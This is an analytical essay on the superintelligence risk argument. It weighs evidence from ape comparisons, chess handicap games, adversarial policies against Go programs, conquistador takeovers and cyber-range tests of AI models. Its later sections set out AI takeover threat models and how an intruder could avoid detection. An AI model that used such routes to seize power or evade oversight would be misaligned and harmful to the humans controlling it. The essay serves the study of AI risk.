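# What a far more intelligent system could do and would choose to do: how to assess the argument

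## What the argument claims and what it means by intelligence

A superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such a system could be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm. They claim that a machine much better than people at thinking might come to control what happens to them, and that being good at thinking does not by itself make a machine pursue what people want. The argument needs both claims, because a very powerful system would be no threat if it cared about people, and a system that did not care about people would be no threat if it could not get anything done.

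### The premises in order

1. A system far more intelligent than people is possible.
2. Such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.
3. Its intelligence would not fix its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.
4. Many of the final goals it might have would give it reason to use the advantage against people.

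If all four are true, anyone who builds such a system without making sure of its goals puts humanity at risk.

Other writers divide the argument differently. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends this version against their criticism. These two premises leave open the possibility that a system whose only goal was to prove theorems would leave everyone alone. The fourth premise above is meant to close that gap.

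*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a longer and more ambitious version of the argument. In this version, a superintelligence is likely within decades to centuries, is likely to gain a decisive advantage, and would probably take all or most of the reachable universe for purposes at odds with human values. These claims are about what is likely, while the four premises above are mostly about what could happen and so support only a conclusion about what could happen. Estimating the size of the risk requires probabilities, so the last part of the assessment is to combine the steps into one estimate.

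Most of the evidence on the first premise appears alongside the definitions below. Assessing the second premise takes four steps: estimating how far ability can make up for fewer resources, tracing the routes from ability to power, allowing for what faster thinking cannot speed up, and judging whether the resulting advantage would be decisive. Assessing the third requires asking whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence, whether a system that can reflect would change its goals, and how ability and values are related in the systems people have trained. A reader can test the fourth by predicting what the system would choose to do.

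The part of the argument about goals depends on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals (goals that matter only because they help achieve a final one), such as survival and resources.

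### Where it came from

Alan Turing had made the argument's claim about power by 1951. He thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him in a timeline of early ideas.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's wartime codebreaking team, added a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes the passage only as far as the line that this machine would be the last invention people need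 ever make. The longer quotation on Bookmate includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him.

None of the four premises requires an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis of rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. Someone could fully accept this and still think that a superintelligence built slowly would be dangerous. An explosion is relevant to the second premise, though, because it would let one system get far ahead before anyone else caught up.

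The part about goals took longer to develop. Häggström finds the whole argument in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, though the orthogonality thesis is only implicit there. Yudkowsky's example was an old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated human attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the observer's mind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quoted the passage, named and formulated both theses, and credited Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering 2008 papers on the goals that advanced systems would tend to share. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at length.

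### Choosing a definition

Bostrom's 2012 paper and his 2014 book use "intelligence" in different ways. In the paper it means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. Bostrom chose this sense because the question was what various systems would do, and a system can be formidable without being wise or fully rational. The book's definition of superintelligence, given at the top of this section, compares a system with people across nearly all cognitive domains. Critics charge that the argument shifts from one sense to the other. Whether they are right depends on whether a system able to reflect would change its goals.

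The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance is far above any existing system's, and it suits work that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the others, so they differ much more in what they can do directly than in what they can eventually achieve.

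These differences are easy to underrate. In the summary's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Chalmers would not count all three forms, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He reserves the term superintelligence for a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A very fast copy of an ordinary person would meet Bostrom's standard but not Chalmers's, and it might be dangerous even though it fails the stricter one.

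### A measure that leaves the goals open

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies and robots. They settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts among the definitions closest to consensus. Then they turned it into a formula:

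$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a number, the reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose workings a computer program can specify, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
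- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for most.
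- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only two environments existed, one with a 10-bit description and one with a 20-bit description. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.00088. An agent with the opposite results scores about 0.00000086, roughly a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores very low because it is superb at one fairly complex game but useless at everything else.

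The formula does not specify a goal. The goal is "implicit in the environment", which supplies the reward. For example, one environment might reward an agent for making paperclips, and another, otherwise identical, might reward it for destroying them. Both belong to $E$, the second needs at most a short extra instruction, and an agent that learns well will tend to succeed in either. The environment also determines the agent's patience, because Legg and Hutter left the timing of rewards to it. They considered shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate but rejected this because it would build an arbitrary planning horizon into the definition. The weights favour environments with short descriptions, but the length of a description has nothing to do with whether the goal is good for people.

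The measure was designed to be neutral in this way, so it clearly defines what intelligence without built-in values would be. For the same reason, it is not evidence that real systems combine high intelligence with arbitrary goals.

No program can compute $K$ exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also treats intelligence as doing what would be expected to work across many possible worlds, which can still fail in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" over each. Saying yes has always brought the money, so at the thirteenth note an intelligent player says yes, and the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might have said no and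 lived. A struggle between a machine and humanity would happen once, in one world, so the machine's high average across many worlds would not settle the outcome.

### Superintelligence measured against organisations

Organisations produce most of the human achievements that matter for power, and a machine that outthinks any individual could still be far less capable than a research field or a large company. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, therefore reserves "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

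An artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the argument defines it, would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do it perhaps ten times faster. Without the limit on technology, the experts could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so humans would meet any standard by definition. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify as ASIs, although they are superhuman at predicting protein structures and at playing Go. A single ASI may consist of millions of interacting copies.

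A higher bar for intelligence makes the first premise harder to establish and the second easier. Even so, meeting that bar does not show that a system could dominate the world. Ten thousand experts working on one problem are a small part of humanity, and Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

As reasons to expect machines to get that far, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow with more computing power.

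| Advantage | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Present language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power can make each line of reasoning faster, or run more of them side by side |
| Working memory and memorisation | A machine can hold far more in mind at once, and store large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to better hardware, possibly while running |
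| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system along with everything it has learned, and pause or restore it |
| Sharing of experience | Copies can exchange what they learn directly, including the raw learning signal |

Bostrom's book had a similar list, which included components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel between them about two million times faster than signals in the brain. Genewein and colleagues note some possible advantages of brains. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces humans to form deep, abstract models of the world, which a machine that communicates much faster might never need to develop.

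The list makes the case for the first premise much shorter. Anyone who has a machine as capable as a good human scientist, and enough hardware, can run it faster and run many copies. Speed and collective superintelligence then look like matters of engineering and cost, at least for work that can be divided. Quality superintelligence needs a separate argument. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *The Problem* (2024), it adds that the width of the birth canal restricted the growth of human brains, and that nothing comparable restricts a data centre. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human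 in three days.

Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous score, so that record is weak evidence about messier subjects. Genewein and colleagues mention more recent results beyond games, including AI runs that produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time a basic logic problem requires, and others that found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. A system can check its own answers in these areas too. Even so, the first premise requires only possibility, and it looks like the safest of the four.

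### Whether intelligence is one scale

Calling a system "far more intelligent" suggests a single scale, with mice near one end, people further along and machines beyond them. Many people doubt that such a scale exists. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that human abilities draw on many skills, which sometimes support one another, sometimes have little connection and sometimes interfere with one another. Chalmers adds that even if one general factor links abilities within the human population, the link may not hold in machines. Present systems give the doubt some support. MIRI expects weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and Genewein and colleagues also expect ability profiles to be jagged.

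Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and counts one system as more intelligent than another only if it is better on at least one of them and worse on none. This definition leaves many pairs of minds unranked. Under it, a machine better than any human at mathematics but slightly worse at reading faces would be neither more nor less intelligent than a human.

The better reply to the objection is that the argument requires superiority only in the abilities that yield power. Bostrom's candidates, which he called cognitive superpowers, were strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to amplify intelligence itself. A system well ahead of humanity in most of these could still be very dangerous, even if it were bad at other things, such as writing poetry.

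Chalmers also restates Good's intelligence explosion without assuming a single quantity called intelligence. His version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a system that programs well can write one that programs better. It also needs improvements in that ability to bring improvements in whatever other abilities we care about. His examples include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. He says it is a substantive question whether any of these would improve along with programming. He suspects that enough would to make an explosion interesting, but offers this only as a hunch.

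The reply works, but it makes the second premise harder to support. Without a single scale of intelligence, we cannot infer skill at persuasion from skill at mathematics. The second premise therefore needs separate evidence for each ability on the list and for each link from ability to power.

### Defining power into intelligence

The most common mistake in presenting the argument is to define intelligence as the ability to get what one wants, then present as a finding that a superintelligent system would get what it wants. The definition itself is reasonable. Häggström quotes a version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Häggström also acknowledges that a paperclip-maximising machine with enough instrumental intelligence would reach its goal by definition,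 because that kind of intelligence is the ability to reach goals. This is true, but it leaves open whether any machine could have enough of it to defeat humanity.

Suppose a model beats every human on tests of forecasting, mathematics and planning, and someone argues that the model is superintelligent, that superintelligent systems achieve their goals, and that the model would therefore prevail over anyone who tried to stop it. If "superintelligent" means having those test scores, the second premise is a guess about the world that needs evidence about money, machinery, allies and time. If it means achieving goals whatever the opposition, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is unsupported, since no one has tested the model against determined opposition.

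The solution is to distinguish instrumental intelligence, capability and power. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means. Capability is what a system can get done in given conditions, and power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A brilliant strategist in solitary confinement still has all her skill but almost no power. It helps to replace each use of "superintelligent" with the particular abilities the speaker has evidence for and see whether the conclusion still follows.

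A definition of superintelligence can easily include power. MIRI, for example, defines an ASI as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". This makes the second premise almost true by definition, but it moves all of that premise's uncertainty to the first, which now depends on whether anyone can build a machine with military superiority over humanity.

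## Estimating how far ability can make up for fewer resources

A newly built AI system, however intelligent, may start with no money, no soldiers and no right to own anything, while humanity starts with all three. The premise that such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on how much ability it takes to make up for a given shortage of resources. Nobody can measure this directly, because there is no superintelligence to test. People instead draw mostly on evidence from other apes, games and the European conquests of the sixteenth century. All of this evidence is relevant, but it is usually inconclusive.

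### Humans and other apes

Bostrom made the best-known comparison in a radio interview (KVPR, 2015). He said humans are powerful relative to other animals because of their intelligence. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their fate depends on humans. He said machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us in the same way. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell's version, in which the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them.

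Humans came to dominate physically stronger animals despite starting with no advantage in territory or numbers, and their brains had a lot to do with it. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how large the difference in ability has to be or which abilities matter.

Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to this gap. He thinks the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless against a machine. Someone making the argument would have to identify what the machine can do and explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Brock complains that in the version he keeps hearing, "Better at a task becomes generally smarter", and a few steps later the conversation has reached extinction. He is right about the comparison, but his objection doesn't show that the premise is false, and direct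 tests of AI systems in hacking and persuasion can supply some of what he asks for.

The writer Kevin Kelly claimed that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this is little help to them when they survive only because we let them. Short-term memory is evidently not the ability that put humans in charge, and many of the tests on which a machine beats us could likewise measure abilities that don't give it control.

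Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, attributes humans' success to their ability to learn from one another over generations, which lets useful accidents and small improvements add up to techniques no individual could have invented. In the Inquirer's *Our collective brain* (2016), he imagines parachuting a troop of capuchin monkeys and a team of office colleagues into a remote African forest, with no tools or clothes, and counting the survivors after a year. He bets on the monkeys. The colleagues don't know which plants are toxic or how to make a fire without matches, and they could not work these things out fast enough, however clever they were. An article from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR discusses his argument alongside the case of the Arctic explorer John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships.

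If Henrich is right, larger and better-connected groups should have better technology even when their members are no cleverer. His main historical example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians lost or never developed bone tools, fitted cold-weather clothing, boomerangs and durable boats, while people on the mainland kept advancing. Some archaeologists dispute that population size explains this.

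Comparisons of individual apes and humans also give him some support. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes trained chimpanzees that often beat people at recalling the order of digits flashed on a screen and settle faster on the best strategy in a simple guessing game. Collins has doubts about the conclusion that humans have no advantage in raw brainpower. Herrmann, Call and colleagues, in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave a large battery of tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world and better than both ape species on social ones. But these results are for young children, and adult humans can do physics.

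The best evidence for Henrich's view may be in Bostrom's own book. Bostrom writes that a few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to feed another million people. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and it now needs about ninety minutes. Human brains can't have changed much since 5000 BC, so nearly all of the later acceleration must have come from more people, denser settlement, specialised work and accumulated knowledge.

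Bostrom would not regard this as an objection. On the first page of the book he attributes human success to minor changes in the brain that let people think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations. Henrich also thinks that learning from others requires unusual psychological capacities, so they agree that a fairly small cognitive difference set off this accumulation. Henrich adds that it took a very long time and a great many people, and that a single brilliant individual outside the process would have had little power.

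Present AI models learn from a large part of what humans have written, so they start with much of the accumulated knowledge that Henrich's office workers lack. Copies of a digital system can also share what they learn, so many copies together resemble a very large and well-connected collective brain.

This answer is good, with two reservations. First, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats innovation as something whole populations produce, driven by how much people interact, how accurately they pass ideas on, and how varied their ideas are. Copies of one model could do extremely well on the first two but badly on the third, because they would tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Second, much useful knowledge was never written down. People who run chip factories or negotiate with customs officials learn a good deal of it on the job, and a system would have to get it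 from them.

### Chess without a queen

Games allow something closer to measurement. Chess players compare their strength with a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of players A and B.
- $E_A$ is the score A can expect per game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If it is 800 points higher, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player would score about nine points in the first case and one in the second.

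These figures assume that both players start with the same pieces. Measuring how far ability can make up for fewer resources requires taking pieces away from the stronger player. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have done this on a large scale, building on its standard engine and neural networks. Their programs had played more than a million handicap games by December 2025.

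The most careful test took place at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The humans had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. Leela, moving at blitz speed on a home computer, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 0.71 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 155 points under the Elo formula. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook played like someone rated 2321, a strong master. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and Leela with all its pieces is stronger than any human, so the missing rook lowered its rating by more than 560 points.

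How much a player is hurt by starting without a rook depends heavily on how much time the players have. In three-minute games with two seconds added per move, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, a performance rating of 2909. The same handicap was therefore nearly 600 rating points less damaging when the humans had less time to think.

Leela has also beaten grandmasters in fast games despite larger handicaps. In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over a series of blitz games in which it started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and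 only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25. The forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that when Leela played without its queen and the human had every piece, the grandmaster Nikita Petrov won 21 games, lost 79 and drew 15 as black. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura did better at queen odds, drawing a match of very fast games, but lost 9.5 to 4.5 in blitz when Leela was missing only a rook.

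Leela manages this without playing the best moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in handicap games, keeping up the tension matters much more, even if that means giving away another pawn or two. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the developers also train the programs against networks that imitate human players. So practice against the kinds of mistakes people make partly compensates for the missing queen, and a system with the same general ability but no such practice might do much worse.

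The odds games show that ability can make up for a large deficit, but they can't show that it makes up for every deficit, such as that of a machine that starts with nothing and tries to defeat humanity. Without a queen, Leela still has 30 of the full army's 39 points on the beginner's count, which values a queen at nine pawns. Kaufman thinks this count is misleading for the opening position, but Leela keeps most of its army on any reasonable count. A new AI system would have a far smaller share of the world's resources. Chess also has handicaps that no ability can overcome. For example, a lone king will not beat a king and queen, whoever is playing it.

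### Weak players against superhuman Go programs

Results in Go point the other way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans, even though the attacking program loses to amateurs.

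It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges such rings so badly that for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anybody.

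This is a problem for Elo ratings as well as for KataGo. Elo ratings place every player on a single scale, so they can't represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat ordinary amateurs, and those amateurs beat the attacker.

A natural reply is that a blind spot, once found, is easy to fix. KataGo's developers tried. From December 2022 they started a small fraction of its training games from positions containing the ring, and the original attack nearly stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further and got it back to winning 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

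| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | One attacker won 91% of games with a new trick; another still won 56% with the ring when KataGo searched very deeply |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A new attacker won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender |
| A different kind of neural network | The ring attack still worked |

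The defences helped somewhat, since some attacks weakened when the defender searched more positions before each move. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that another network design significantly reduced an attack's success rate, which had been 70.44%. But none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tried passed the harder test of surviving an attacker trained specifically against it.

A system can therefore be very strong on average and still lose to a much weaker opponent. This offers some reassurance to people who might one day oppose a superintelligence, but the attackers could query an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and future opponents may not have that advantage. People who kept a copy of a dangerous system might be able to search it for weaknesses in the same way. The same method could also work against people if a system had accurate enough models of them to practise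 on.

### Small forces that conquered large states

In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses these cases to argue that an AI might not have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, since the conquistadors won without such strength. He considers the model of takeover that requires it too simple. On that model, an AI that starts in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike intelligence or an enormous technological lead.

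Cortés's campaigns against the Aztecs provide a rough test of how much his success depended on skill, because he failed and then succeeded. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a great many people, including the new emperor. When Cortés came back in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside him, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. His skill can't have changed much in a year, so the epidemic and the larger alliance seem to have made the difference.

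Disease helped the Spanish by luck. Their alliances are harder to classify, because Cortés did not create the hatred of Aztec rule, but he had the skill to notice it and use it. Pizarro similarly arrived just after a civil war had split the Inca empire, and he won at first by seizing its ruler, as Cortés had seized Moctezuma. Both men also had an advantage in battle from steel swords and horses, which they had brought from Europe rather than developed themselves. Any exact division between these causes would be guesswork, but skill seems to have mattered mostly by helping the Spanish get more out of their other advantages.

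The third case involved no epidemic. Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* points out that Europe then had no obvious technological lead over India or China, and that Portugal was tiny. But Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and his ships carried heavy guns. He also captured ports, which is much easier than ruling whole countries.

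All three cases call for caution, partly because they were picked for their success. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four came out alive. More importantly, there is no reason to think that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They differed in equipment, immunity and knowledge, so the conquests are weak evidence about what a gap in intelligence would do. Kokotajlo acknowledges in the original post, AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, that he is no historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. They do undermine the assumption that a small force must outgrow everybody else before it can win, since it can sometimes take over an existing organisation or get one enemy to fight another.

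### A checklist for comparisons like these

Four questions help in judging how far a comparison carries over to a struggle between people and a machine.

1. **Are the rules fixed?** In chess, nobody can bribe the arbiter or bring in a second army. Open rules give a clever player many more ways to win, but they also make practice in a simulator a poorer guide to what will happen.
2. **What is hidden?** Both chess players see the whole board. Where facts are missing, better reasoning can't always replace them, and there are physical limits on prediction too. Secrecy can also help the weaker side, as it helped Pizarro, whose intentions Atahualpa badly misjudged.
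3. **Can the opponent change the game?** Russell says that we can no more "just switch it off" than beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo's operators could have unplugged it at any time, because the plug was not part of the game. Whether people could do the same to a superintelligence depends on what it controls by then and whether they notice in time.
4. **How many attempts does each side get?** Xiong had a losing record on his first day against Leela, and Blass, in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, found its queen-odds version too easy to prepare against after earlier games. Someone who can lose and try again learns the opponent's habits. A machine whose first attempt fails may not get a second, and neither may people who lose control once.

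Sceptics counter the gorilla example with one about a cat. A brilliant man wants to put his cat in its carrier, but the cat doesn't want to go. He may understand cats perfectly, but he can't argue it into the carrier, and it is quicker than he is and has claws. His far greater intelligence doesn't seem to help him.

The checklist shows that the cat's position is worse than it looks, and the man will probably get it to the vet. The rules are open, so he can use a towel, a sedative or a friend's help. He can hide the carrier until the last moment and shut the bedroom door, while the cat can do little except get under the bed. If he fails today, he can leave the carrier out with food in it and try again next week.

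A person gets the better of a cat by using hands, doors, money and time, and his intelligence matters because it tells him how to use them. If he were only a voice on a speakerphone in the same room, with the same intelligence and knowledge of cats, the cat could stay where it was until he persuaded someone else in the house to pick it up.

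## Tracing the routes from ability to power

A newly built AI system would start out with plenty of skill but no physical means of acting. It could make up for this in four main ways: entering computer systems, persuading people, inventing technology, and earning or taking money. On each route, several steps lie between being good at something and having power over people who object. Tests of present systems mostly cover the early steps, which are the easiest to test. So it helps to ask which step an impressive result measured and what obstacles the system would face outside the test.

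### Entering computer systems

An intruder has to get into a network and then extend its control until it reaches something valuable. It also has to keep its access after the owners notice, or finish before they do, and turn that access into something lasting, such as money, secrets or control of machinery. The first two steps are technical problems, but the last two depend much more on what the owners do.

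The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to measure the technical part. In April 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

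The hard network, Zero Energy, took AISI and a security firm five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders planted no way in, so the models had to find unintended routes. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

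A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still win twelve out of twelve about one time in twenty, so a perfect record doesn't show that the model never fails. But luck can't explain the difference between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three conditions limit what the test shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards matter a lot to anyone worried about criminals using the public version, but less here, because the argument concerns what a system could do, and we can't assume today's safeguards would restrain a far more capable one. The head start makes the result somewhat less impressive.

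The missing defenders are the most important of the three. AISI had earlier said that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has a 2% chance of alerting somebody. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.98 to the power of 32, or about 52%. If each step has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, it falls to about 19%. The 2% and 5% are invented, and a careful intruder would learn which steps are likely to set off alerts, but the example shows why an unmonitored network can be so much easier to attack than the same network with competent people watching it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders because models may soon beat every test that has only passive defences.

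Cheap attempts favour the attacker. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about six thousand runs, and an attacker who fails against one company can move on to the next. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success and can choose their target and timing, while defenders decide how to arrange their networks, can monitor them, and can recover after a breach. Lohn found no single answer to which side AI will help, and thought it would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

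Results on real products are more mixed than those on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AISI nevertheless thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion requires a model to be able to break into every system.

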